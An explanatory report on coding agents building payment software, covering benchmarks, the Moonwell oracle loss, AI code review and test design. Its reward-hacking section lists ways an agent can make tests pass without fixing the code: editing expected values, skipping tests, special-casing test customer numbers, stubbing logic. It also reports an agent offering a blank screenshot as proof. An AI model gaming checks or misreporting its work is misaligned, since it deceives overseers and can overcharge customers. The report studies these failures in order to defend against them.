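Prasad and colleagues ran 69 scenarios: 24 on one-time payments, 26 on subscriptions and 19 on Connect, Stripe's product for marketplaces that collect money for other sellers. The coding agents' tasks include building a checkout page, billing customers by usage, managing a subscription priced per user and splitting a payment between a marketplace and a seller. A role-playing AI agent drives each scenario. The requirements are well specified, so the coding agents don't face the vague tickets that Checkout.com tries to filter out. An earlier benchmark by Stripe had only 11 environments, each with the code, databases and scripts that a business might start from.

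The team tested 14 combinations of a model and a harness, which is the program that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools. Each combination attempted the scenarios both with and without a Stripe plugin that supplies current guidance on the company's products.

Stripe reports an average score, which gives partial credit, and a strict pass rate, which counts a run only if it meets every necessary criterion.

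| Model | Average score, without → with plugin | Strict pass rate, without → with plugin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.5% → 90.0% | 41.9% → 52.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85.6% → 89.6% | 39.0% → 50.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.1% → 85.2% | 28.4% → 43.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79.5% → 84.6% | 25.4% → 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.5% → 86.2% | 35.3% → 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.0% → 82.6% | 29.4% → 33.1% |
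| Gemini 4 Argon | 74.3% → 77.6% | 20.6% → 31.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 73.5% → 76.2% | 23.5% → 30.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 72.0% → 79.1% | 17.3% → 29.1% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 73.4% → 80.8% | 21.5% → 28.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 72.0% → 75.8% | 21.3% → 26.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.2% → 75.0% | 21.1% → 25.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 68.1% → 72.6% | 18.5% → 21.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.8% → 72.7% | 11.2% → 21.6% |

Across all the agents, the average score is 78.1% and the strict pass rate is 29.4%. A gap this wide is to be expected when tasks have several requirements. An agent with an independent 78% chance of meeting each of five criteria would meet all five only 29% of the time.

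The strict rate is the better guide for payments, because an integration that charges the right amount but ignores refunds is still broken. However, a strict failure doesn't always mean somebody would lose money. Stripe also has a commercial interest in agents choosing its current products and recommended patterns.

Small differences in the table mean little because each figure rests on about 138 runs, which gives most of the strict rates a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The plugin's effect on Opus 5.5's strict rate amounts to a single run. Price is also a poor guide to performance. With the plugin, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.61 a run and did about as well as GPT-6 Astra at $3.63.

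Agents often used outdated versions of Stripe's interface, which are more common than the current one in the public code that models learn from. Without the plugin, 7% of the parameters in the agents' calls to Stripe were out of date, and in one scenario GPT-6.1 Sol used a parameter that Stripe had recently removed. Stripe has also seen agents miss important features and invent ones that don't exist.

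The plugin cut the outdated parameters to 1.3%, and the agents' web searches fell by 96%. But the strict pass rate, averaged across the table's columns, rose only from 25% to 33%, so most runs still failed on something other than an old parameter. A payment company that gives its agents accurate documentation, as Stripe does with its rule files, should expect a real improvement but will still need to check the code's logic.

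### A notice that arrives twice, or too early

Prasad and colleagues say that a good integration includes handling webhooks. A webhook is a notice that the payment company's server sends to the shop's server when something happens, such as a successful payment. If the shop's server doesn't confirm receipt in time, the payment company sends the notice again, so the shop may get the same notice twice or get notices out of order.

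This invented example shows how code can pass sensible tests and still lose money. A shop sells $80 of store credit, and an agent writes the following logic:

```
when a notice arrives:
    if the notice is "payment succeeded":  credit = credit + 80
    if the notice is "payment refunded":   credit = credit - 80
```

The agent also writes two tests. The first sends a payment notice and expects a credit of $80. The second sends a payment notice and then a refund notice, and expects zero. Both pass, and a reviewer will probably find them reasonable.

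Then a payment notice arrives twice, and a customer who paid $80 has $160 to spend. The shop asks the agent to fix this. The agent adds a status to each order, so that the code ignores a second payment notice:

```
when a notice arrives:
    if the notice is "payment succeeded" and status is not "paid":
        credit = credit + 80
        status = "paid"
    if the notice is "payment refunded" and status is "paid":
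        credit = credit - 80
        status = "refunded"
```

It adds a third test, which sends the payment notice twice and expects $80. All three tests now pass, but the code is still wrong:

| Notices, in order of arrival | Correct credit | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Payment, refund | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Payment, payment | $80 | **$160** | $80 |
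| Refund, payment | $0 | $0 | **$80** |
| Payment, refund, payment | $0 | **$80** | **$80** |

If the refund notice arrives first, the second version ignores it because the order isn't marked as paid yet. The payment notice then adds $80 of credit, even though the customer has already been refunded that $80. The first version handled this case correctly, so the fix introduced a regression, a change that breaks something that used to work.

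A safer design keeps a list of payments and refunds and works out the credit from it:

```
when a notice arrives:
    if this payment or refund is not on the list, add it
    credit = payments on the list - refunds on the list
```

Duplicate notices have no effect, and the order of arrival doesn't change the final sum. The list should identify each payment or refund by its own number, not the notice's number, because two different notices may describe the same payment. The database also has to reject duplicates, in case two copies arrive at the same instant. If the refund arrives first, the credit is briefly −$80, which the shop should treat as no available credit.

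One test would have caught both faulty versions. It sends two copies of the payment notice and one refund notice in all three possible orders, and expects to end with $0 each time. The first version ends with $80 in every order, and the second does so in two of the three. The test is easy to write once someone thinks of it, but InfoQ (2026) reports that practitioners who looked at Stripe's earlier benchmark complained that many evaluations of agents still miss idempotency, retries and errors in what a program has permission to do.

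### Moonwell: a missing multiplication

A gap of this kind in the tests at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service that runs on several blockchains, led to a loss in February 2026. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, a pricing error came from pull request 578, which a Moonwell contributor submitted with Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author.

Moonwell's borrowers pledge one digital asset as security and borrow another. If the pledged asset loses too much value, other users can repay part of the loan and take the asset, which is called liquidation. The software gets its prices from a component called an oracle. One of the assets, cbETH, is worth slightly more than the cryptocurrency ether (ETH), so finding its dollar price takes a multiplication:

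1.12 ETH per cbETH × about $1,960 per ETH ≈ $2,200

The new code left out the second number, so the oracle reported a price of $1.12. This made the borrowers' collateral look almost worthless, and liquidators took 1,096 cbETH. Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in loans with no collateral. MPost's *Moonwell Introduces Recovery Plan And DAO Consolidation Strategy After Oracle Misconfiguration Incident* (2026) reports that a later count put the net losses of about 181 borrowers at $2.68 million.

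Moonwell's monitoring detected the error, and its team put strict caps on new deposits and borrowing. But correcting the oracle required five days of voting and waiting, a delay meant to prevent hasty changes, so the faulty price stayed in place and liquidations of existing loans continued.

The pull request had a human author, and the change had presumably passed a vote, since MPost links the losses to a numbered governance proposal, MIP-X43, but neither stopped the error. Mikko Ohtamaa of the trading software firm Trading Strategy pointed out that an automated integration test would normally catch such an error whoever wrote it, and that there was "no test case for price sanity". A test could compare the oracle's output with the price on a large exchange and fail if they differed by more than 5%. In this case they differed by a factor of almost 2,000. The live system could also have run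 this comparison and paused liquidations when it failed.

OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in an incident database, attributes the faulty code to AI. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a co-author label doesn't show whether the person or the model left out the multiplication. Two other pricing failures with different causes had already left Moonwell with $5.4 million of bad debt in the previous October and November. The case is better evidence that prices need testing than that agents have a special weakness.

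### Building on an agent's code

Payment software lasts for decades, and later changes build on earlier ones. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents have more trouble extending agent-written code than human-written code.

The study used 1,377 tasks from four coding benchmarks based on real open-source projects. For each task, the researchers removed the contents of some functions and asked an agent to write them again. Both the agent's version and the original human code had to pass the project's existing tests. An agent then attempted a second task, a real bug fix or new feature from the project's history, once on the human version and once on the agent's. Because the second task and its tests stayed the same, a difference in success should come mainly from whether a human or an agent wrote the earlier code.

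All four models could be compared on 406 tasks. Adding up the published results gives these totals:

| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 | 191 |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 |

Three of the four models did noticeably worse on agent code, and GPT-5 did equally well on both. The largest fall on any benchmark was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on a set of longer tasks from professional codebases. On average, performance fell about twice as much on tasks that reorganised existing code as on bug fixes.

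The researchers ran each combination only once, so some individual results were due to chance, but chance should not favour either side. In the full set, the two versions led to different outcomes in 454 cases, and the human code did better in 64% of them.

Measures of the first piece of code's length and complexity did not explain the difference. The code feature most clearly linked to it was a change in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors. When the agent's version had such a change, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. All twelve measured features together explained only a small part of the outcomes. An AI judge labelled the changes, and the researchers checked a sample of 50.

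An agent could change error handling in payment code in a way the tests don't catch. For example, a function might look up a shop's fee and stop with an error if there is none on record. An agent rewrites it to return zero instead. Every shop in the tests has a fee, so the tests pass. Months later, another agent uses the function to calculate payouts, and a new shop without a fee on record gets the full $80 from a sale instead of $77.60. The ledger still balances, because zero is a valid fee. With the original version, the payout would have failed and somebody would have looked into it.

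One weakness of the study is that its final tests come from the projects' own history and were written with the human code in mind. An agent's version might be good but fail because it behaves differently from what those tests check for. In that case, "less maintainable" would be too harsh a description, but the difference could still cause problems for a payment company, because its other services also depend on how the old code behaved, including in cases that no test covers.

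### Regressions over months of changes

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built by researchers at Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba, tests coding agents on longer sequences of changes. Its 100 tasks come from 68 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with an old version of a program and ends with a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart.

Two agents share the work. The architect checks which of the later version's tests still fail and writes up to five requirements in plain language, and the programmer changes the code to meet them. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds, so a bad decision in an early round can cause problems in later ones.

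The score after each round is the share of the gap that the agents have closed. If the old version passes 50 tests, the later one passes 100 and the agents' version passes 80, the score is:

(80 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.6

If they break things and only 40 tests pass, the score is (40 − 50) ÷ 50 = −0.2. The benchmark averages the scores from all rounds and can give later rounds more weight, which rewards code that stays easy to change.

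The most important result for payments is the zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which the agents never broke a passing test. Most of the 20 models stayed below 25%, and only two versions of Claude Opus exceeded 50%.

Even a 50% chance of finishing a task without a regression is compatible with good performance on each change. If every task used all 20 rounds and the risk were the same each time, it would mean a 3.4% risk of a regression per round (0.966^20 ≈ 0.5), and a 25% chance would mean a 6.7% risk. Single-task benchmarks make agents look more reliable than this because they test only one round.

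CI would catch these regressions because each one makes an existing test fail. At a company that blocks merges until the tests pass, they would delay work but wouldn't reach customers. The risk comes from similar mistakes in behaviour that no test covers, which SWE-CI can't measure. A payment company could estimate how many of these mistakes its agents make by running the agents on old versions of its own code and checking the results with tests that engineers wrote later, after incidents.

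Chen and colleagues also compared code style on the tasks the agents solved. Of the 20 models, 15 followed surface rules such as line length and naming better than the human programmers did, but all 20 did worse than the programmers on an index based partly on complexity. That index may not matter much in practice, since Patel and colleagues found no link between complexity and later failures, but neat formatting is still a poor reason to review code less carefully.

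Neither study covers the models that companies use today. Patel and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and other models that their developers have since replaced, and *SWE-CI* dates from March 2026. Chen and colleagues found that each developer's newer models always scored higher than its older ones, and that models released in 2026 had improved by much more than their predecessors. Current agents therefore probably cause fewer regressions, but the problem may not have gone away. In Stripe's much more recent test, the best agent still missed a necessary criterion in nearly half its runs.

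### Passing a test without doing the task

The agents' errors described so far were honest mistakes, but an agent can also make a test pass without doing the work the test is meant to check, which researchers call reward hacking. The report from the AI security company Gray Swan, as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, traces this behavior to training. Developers reward a model when its work passes an automatic check, so it can learn to pass the check without doing the work.

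Take the test that sends one payment notice twice and expects a credit of $80. The first version of the store-credit code fails it with $160. An agent told to "make the tests pass" could:

- change the expected credit in the test from 80 to 160
- mark the test as one to skip
- make the code ignore repeated notices only for the customer number that the test uses
- replace the part of the program that adds credit with a stand-in that always returns 80

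All four pass CI, and real customers would still get $160. The first two are easy to spot in a short pull request, but the third is harder because it looks like ordinary code and leaves the test untouched.

An agent can also look up the answer to a test. The US standards agency NIST calls this solution contamination, meaning that the agent uses information it would not have in the real situation the test imitates. It is less clear which lookups are acceptable in a company's codebase, because engineers want agents to search old code. Copying an earlier fix is good practice, but an agent should not read a test's expected values and return them.

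Bhati cites *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of very long programming tasks, in which reward hacking occurred in 13.8% of runs. Gray Swan has since published rates for current models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in early December 2026, which records how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

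On another benchmark, CheatBench from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate at 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Muse Spark 1.3 was next at 39%. Both benchmarks put Claude Opus 5.5 far ahead of Grok, so they are useful for choosing a model. But a payment company can't use them to predict how often an agent will cheat on the company's own code, because that depends on how many chances the agent gets and how hard the honest solution is.

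If a model handles a thousand tasks a week, each with one chance to cheat, it would cheat about eight times at a 0.8% cheating rate and about 41 times at a 4.1% rate. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the problem. Such instructions are easy to add, but for code that moves money, a company needs a safeguard that works even when the model doesn't follow them.

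### Tests the agent can neither see nor edit

The most direct safeguard is to keep some tests out of the agent's reach. Benchmarks already do this when they grade agents with hidden tests, and a payment company can do the same with its own changes:

1. Engineers who know the payment code write tests for the rules that must hold, such as one charge per order however many notices arrive.
2. They store these tests in a separate repository, and neither the agent nor its search tools have permission to read it.
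3. The agent works with the ordinary tests until it considers the task done.
4. A separate machine runs the hidden tests on the finished change. The agent has no access to this machine.
5. If a hidden test fails, CI blocks the merge and alerts a person.

The person then has to decide how much to tell the agent. Stating the rule, such as "a repeated notice must not add credit twice", lets the agent fix the fault, whereas sharing the test's code and expected numbers would let it write a special case to pass the test. An agent that can submit its work repeatedly can also learn about a hidden test from the results alone, so the number of attempts needs a limit. Stripe's limit of two CI rounds would be enough.

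The hidden tests should also use new customer numbers, amounts and orders of arrival on each run. Code that ignores duplicates only for customer 1001 would then fail almost at once.

Like Block's review checks, the hidden tests need protection from the agent, so an owner should have to approve any edit to the CI settings that start them or the shared helper files they load. The same rule suits changes to the ordinary tests in payment directories. A total ban on those changes would be impractical because agents sometimes have a good reason to make them, for instance when the shop decides that credit should expire.

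The company can also compare how often an agent's changes pass the visible and hidden tests. If they pass the visible tests 98% of the time but the hidden ones only 80%, either the agent is gaming the visible tests or those tests are too weak. The company can usually tell which by reading the agent's logs. NIST advises evaluators to look actively for cheating. Its testers search transcripts of agents' runs with an automated tool, then have people check what it finds.

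Weak tests are common even when agents don't cheat. Bhati describes research in which many tests written by agents printed values without checking that they were correct. For example, a test that only prints the credit after a duplicate notice will pass whether the credit is $80 or $160. In the same research, agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved, and asking them to write more did not significantly change the results.

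Meta filters the tests its tool writes. In one trial at Instagram that Bhati reports, 75% of the tests could be built, 57% passed reliably and 25% ran code that no earlier test had run. But a test can run a line of code without checking its result, so payment code needs a stricter filter.

Mutation testing checks whether an agent's tests can catch faults by breaking the code on purpose. For example, a program deletes the line that ignores repeated payment notices, or changes a plus to a minus, and then runs the tests. If they still pass, they can't catch that fault, and the company should reject them. The technique is slow on a large codebase but practical for the few files that calculate charges, fees and refunds.

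Neither hidden tests nor mutation testing would have revealed Moonwell's missing multiplication unless somebody had first written a test for the price.

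## Intercom: letting AI approve code, and the dispute over human review

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, has let AI approve code changes with no person involved, something none of the four payment companies has reported doing. In April 2026, Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reported that agents drove more than 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases, and that AI alone approved more than 19%. It also reported that engineers reverted about 0.5% of AI-written back-end changes, compared with about 5% of human-written ones.

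These are striking numbers, but they don't show that AI approves code as safely as people do.

### How a change gets through without a person

Intercom's system assigns each part of a review to a different agent. One agent judges whether the pull request explains the problem properly, and another checks that the code matches the explanation. Others look for safety problems, faulty logic and known bad patterns. The agents also trace how a change affects the rest of the code. In a trial on old pull requests, the system flagged a one-line wording change. Engineers thought it had made a mistake until they saw that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere.

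The system doesn't approve changes that are too large, complex or broad, and tells the author to break them up. Any engineer can ask for a human review instead. AI evaluates about 60% of all pull requests and approves roughly a third of those. Merged code reaches production in 12 minutes on average, and the engineer who ships it has to watch it run and be ready to roll it back.

Intercom labels every AI-approved pull request and keeps the review comments, the approval decision, the test results and a record of the merge. It brought in its auditors before expanding the system, to confirm that these records would satisfy the security standards it follows.

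The records are a good model for a payment company, but the size limit is not, because even a one-line change can charge customers the wrong amount. A safer rule would depend on what the code does. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now*, which credits Intercom's post, describes such a system at a backup software company. AI alone reviews a limited set of low-risk changes, while a change to the code that keeps customers' data separate needs more than one reviewer.

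### Why 0.5% against 5% proves little

Intercom's two revert rates are grouped by who wrote the code, not who approved it. Agents drove 93% of pull requests and AI alone approved 19%, so people probably approved most of the AI-written code, which had a 0.5% revert rate.

The comparison also suffers from selection. At a company where agents write nearly everything, the changes that people still write themselves are unlikely to be typical. They may be urgent repairs, or jobs that an agent has already failed to do. Imagine that engineers revert 0.5% of easy changes and 6% of hard ones, whoever writes or reviews them. If the agents get only easy changes, their revert rate is 0.5%. If 82% of the human-written changes are hard, the human rate is:

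0.82 × 6% + 0.18 × 0.5% ≈ 5%

This reproduces Intercom's tenfold gap without any difference in skill. A comparison of AI-approved and human-approved changes would have the same problem, because the AI does not approve large changes, which go to people instead.

There were no reverts among the just over 100 AI-approved pull requests in Intercom's pilot, but that is a small sample. If 3% of such changes were bad enough to revert, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no reverts in 100. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports 500 AI-approved changes without a production incident at Customer.io, a marketing software company. By the same reasoning, an incident rate above 0.6% is unlikely there. But at Stripe's volume of 1,300 agent-written changes a week, a 0.6% rate would mean nearly eight incidents a week.

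A fair test would randomly send half of the changes that qualify for automatic approval to a human reviewer as well. To detect a doubling of the fault rate from 0.5% to 1%, a company would need about 4,800 changes in each group, by the same rule of thumb as for staged rollouts. Large payment companies produce enough changes to do this within months, and they could start with documentation and internal tools.

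Intercom also reports that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. Downtime is a better measure than reverts because it reflects harm to customers. But Intercom was changing many other things about how it built software in those months, so automatic approval may not have caused the improvement.

### What a revert rate misses

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best long-term evidence on reverts. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly.

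Review changed much more. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of pull requests had tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though it may not be independent of Intercom's own evidence. The researchers don't name the company, but they describe a customer-support platform whose technology chief set the same goal as Intercom's.

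The number of failures can also grow while the revert share stays flat. At April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer produced about 1.4 times as many reverts as before. Bug fixes grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests as a whole. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones, although developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature.

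Payment faults are especially likely to escape this measure. Suppose a change makes one purchase in 100,000 charge the customer twice, and nobody notices until a customer complains seven weeks later. By then, other changes depend on the faulty code, so an engineer writes a correction instead of reverting it. Another team refunds the customers, but the original change never counts as reverted.

A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault. If people read less of the code, they may find fewer faults, which would lower the revert rate even if the code were no better. For at least several months after each merge, a payment company should instead trace every payment error back to the change that caused it, and record how many customers the error affected and how much money was involved.

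### "The End of Code Review"

Intercom still has people approve most changes. In *The End of Code Review* (June 2026), Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argues that people should stop approving routine ones. He makes three claims based on existing research and presents no new experiment.

Monperrus argues that agents can do everything that code review is for: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of its code. Later evidence partly supports him on defects. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers 1,000 open-source changes, each containing a bug that people eventually found. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the merge. In its top five comments, Claude Opus 5 identified 64.2% of the bugs that the human reviewers had missed.

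The agent also missed a fifth of the bugs that people had caught. People and the agent together would have found 82.1% of all the bugs, compared with 71.9% for the agent alone, so removing the people would increase the number of missed bugs by more than half. The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, and the agents did up to 25.5% worse on two private codebases at a large company. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Many payment faults aren't visible in the changed lines either, because the rule that a change breaks is often written somewhere else or not written down at all.

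Newer models still miss many faults that ordinary tests don't catch. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written changes that had all passed a benchmark's tests. Stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 did best at high effort, where it accepted 45% of the wrong changes, compared with 67% at low effort. The true failure rate may be lower, since 32 of the 55 may have failed on something the original request didn't require. Two of the three researchers work for a company that develops a tool that uses AI review to gate code.

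Monperrus argues that human review of AI code is a dead end. He says that people approve agents' code because it looks right and the tests pass, and that they can't keep up anyway. The fall in written comments found by He and colleagues fits the claim about why people approve code. Whether reviewers can keep up depends on how much code needs a careful reading. Reviewing the minions' 1,300 weekly changes at 10 to 20 minutes each would take about 217 to 433 hours. Monperrus cites research showing that developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their time on review, or about five hours a week. At that rate, the work would take 43 to 87 engineers, or twice as many if two people read each change.

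The load is much heavier if it includes the rest of Stripe's AI-assisted work. Reviewing nearly 13,000 pull requests a week would take 2,200 to 4,300 hours, or the review time of 430 to 870 engineers. But if a tenth of those changes affected how money moves, spending half an hour on each would take 650 hours a week, or the review time of 130 engineers. Limited review capacity is a good reason to stop reading every routine change, but not to stop reading changes to the ledger.

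**Monperrus argues that the costs of human review now exceed its benefits.** As agents catch more faults, a reviewer adds less but costs the same. That is probably true for changes to a help page. If a 20-minute review costs $40 and stops one extra fault per 1,000 changes, preventing each fault costs $40,000. Few mistakes on a help page do that much damage, but a payment fault easily can, as ACI's $25 million penalty shows.

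Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must bear legal responsibility. Code that charges cards seems to belong on that list, so people should keep reviewing it even if he is right.

### Accountability and knowledge

Monperrus acknowledges that automatic approval leaves a gap in accountability, because laws and company rules assume that a named person made the decision. Intercom says the engineer who ships a change remains responsible for it. But an engineer who neither wrote nor read the code can't have judged it. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) argues that people should be held responsible only for what they control. For an approver, control means having the time and knowledge to judge the change, and the power to stop it.

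The other objection concerns what a team knows about its own system. Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations when code is merged, and that teams replace lost conversations with mentoring and pair programming. Explanations help only if engineers read them, and attention to code is already falling. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and other organisations with large AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted changes as they had written on changes in early 2024. The figure for other changes was 46%, so reviewers are paying less attention to human-written code too.

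This matters most in an emergency. If payouts stop, an agent can explain the code to the engineer on call within minutes, but the engineer still has to decide whether to resend 40,000 payouts, some of which may already have gone through. An engineer who has reviewed that code for years is more likely to know which of the agent's assumptions to doubt.

### When author and reviewer share a blind spot

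An AI reviewer is less useful if it tends to miss the faults the author makes. If 2% of changes are faulty and a reviewer catches 80% of them, 0.4% of all changes get through with a fault. If the reviewer catches only 40% because it shares the author's blind spots, 1.2% do. At 1,300 changes a week, that is about 16 faulty changes instead of five.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind may not help much. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, together they miss only 4% when their errors are independent, but still 20% when they miss the same faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies this argument to an AI author and reviewer from the same model family. Without an outside description of what the code should do, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap, especially between models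 from the same developer and between more accurate models.

Experiments with code suggest that the overlap is real but partial. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's best model, so that model may simply have been the stronger reviewer. The origin of some of the study's records was also uncertain, and Song excluded one run for that reason.

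Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, varied both roles on 116 programming problems. The reviewer could rewrite the solution but not run it. The table gives the share of final solutions that passed hidden tests:

| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

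Claude's review of its own work fixed three solutions and broke three others, for no net gain. GPT-5.5 improved its own work, so a model can find some of its own mistakes. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed three and broke 13, so using a different model does not guarantee a better result. A reviewer that can only comment or block would not have broken those 13 solutions, which is a good reason not to let a reviewing agent edit payment code.

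A model may also recognise a mistake it has just made if someone asks about it. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed their own code after a mathematical checker had proved it vulnerable, and they identified 78.7% of the flaws. But the researchers had told them to look for security problems, and every sample contained one. A missing business rule is harder to find because nobody has told the reviewer what to look for. Block's written checks supply some of those rules, and Checkout.com's separate reviewer at least compares the code with the ticket afresh.

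Human reviewers may be losing some independence too. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. If one agent wrongly treats a retry as safe and another repeats the mistake in its summary, the reviewer may accept it before reading the code. For payment changes, reviewers should read the code before reading an AI summary.

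An attacker could also exploit the overlap, since a hidden instruction that fools the author may fool the reviewer too. Monperrus acknowledges this risk. At Intercom's average speed, the resulting change would be live 12 minutes after the merge.

A payment company can measure the overlap in its own code. It could collect a few hundred faults that its agents have made, mix them with sound changes, and record which faults each candidate reviewer catches and which sound changes it wrongly rejects. The best reviewer catches the most faults at an acceptable false-alarm rate, regardless of who developed it.

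### Evidence from a running system

One way around shared mistakes is to run the change and show the reviewer what happened, since a program's behaviour doesn't depend on what its author believed about it. In *Make Every PR Prove Itself*, the email security company Abnormal AI describes doing this with more than 200 agent-written pull requests a day. Each pull request must include evidence suited to the change, such as a screenshot, a log entry or a real response from the service. The testing plan goes on the pull request before the agent writes any code.

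In one example, an agent changed a service to also return the time at which a rule had examined a message and the delay since the message was sent. To test the change, the agent started the real service with a real database, added four records with known times, and requested the results a few at a time. Every value matched its record, the delays were correct, and each record appeared exactly once. The reviewer could check these results instead of working out what the code would do.

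The agent runs such tests in a "testbox", which usually starts in under five minutes. Copying the whole platform for every change would cost too much, so all the agents share one running base system. Each testbox replaces only the service the agent is changing and has private copies of the databases it needs. Agents used just over 3,000 testboxes in 30 days, fewer than the pull requests they opened, so some changes probably come with less evidence that they work.

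For the retry change, the evidence would come from a simulated bank that completes an $80 charge and drops the reply. The pull request would include the bank's log:

| Attempt | Faulty loop | Correct loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | key A, charged $80, reply lost | key A, charged $80, reply lost |
| 2 | key B, charged $80, reply received | key A, no new charge, reply received |
| Total charged | **$160** | **$80** |

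Anyone who knows what the shoes cost can see which version is wrong, but an agent that has overlooked lost replies won't choose this test. The payments team should therefore list the evidence that each kind of change requires, and a program outside the agent's control should collect it.

Test evidence can also be misleading. One of Abnormal AI's agents submitted a screenshot of a blank page as proof that a page worked, because the server had returned a success code. The company's screenshot tool now reports how much of the image is a single colour and what text appeared. In another case, two programs did not use the testbox's private database as instructed and silently connected elsewhere. Abnormal AI now records every connection a testbox makes and compares it with the plan.

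That second failure would be much more serious in payments, where a wrong connection could reach real accounts, as it did at ACI. Abnormal AI's testboxes use real cloud credentials and live infrastructure. A payment company should instead isolate its testboxes the way Stripe isolates its devboxes, with invented cards and simulated banks.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes similar failures at a healthcare business whose operator had no formal software training and relied on agents to write and review the code. Some monitors confirmed that backup steps had run but did not check that the backup was usable. One report's pass rate included only checks that had produced results, so it would show 100% if five of 20 checks never ran and the other 15 passed. A payment company's system should treat missing evidence as a failure. The operator also recreated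 faults to see whether the right tests failed, which is a form of mutation testing.

### AI reviewers with the power to block

Another compromise is to let AI block a change while people remain responsible for approving it. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system with up to seven specialised reviewers, including ones for security, performance and code quality. A coordinating agent removes duplicate and doubtful findings, then blocks the merge if there is a critical problem, but not for a single warning in otherwise clean code. The system can also register an approval, but Cloudflare says it doesn't replace human review.

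In its first month, the system reviewed 48,095 changes at an average cost of $1.19 per review, and half of the reviews finished within three minutes and 39 seconds. It reported about 7,400 critical findings. Engineers can override a block by writing "break glass" in a comment, and did so for 0.6% of changes. This low rate suggests that engineers found the blocks tolerable. It does not show that the blocks were correct, since engineers may sometimes have found it easier to change sound code than to argue.

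Even a mediocre AI reviewer can be useful as a first check before human review. If 2% of changes are faulty, the reviewer that catches only 40% of faults would let through faulty changes amounting to 1.2% of the total. People working alone would let through 0.8%, assuming they catch 60% of faults. If the AI goes first and people still catch 60% of what remains, only 0.48% get through. As with Adyen's risk ratings, the benefit disappears if people review less carefully. If they catch only a third of the remaining faults, 0.8% get through, the same as without the AI.

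Cloudflare lists weaknesses in its AI reviewers that matter for payments. They can't confirm that every program relying on a changed interface still works, and they struggle with faults that depend on timing, such as two refunds arriving at once. They also see less of some changes than a person would, because the system hides lock files to reduce noise. These files record the exact version of every outside package, so the AI reviewers could miss a switch to a malicious version if it appeared only there.

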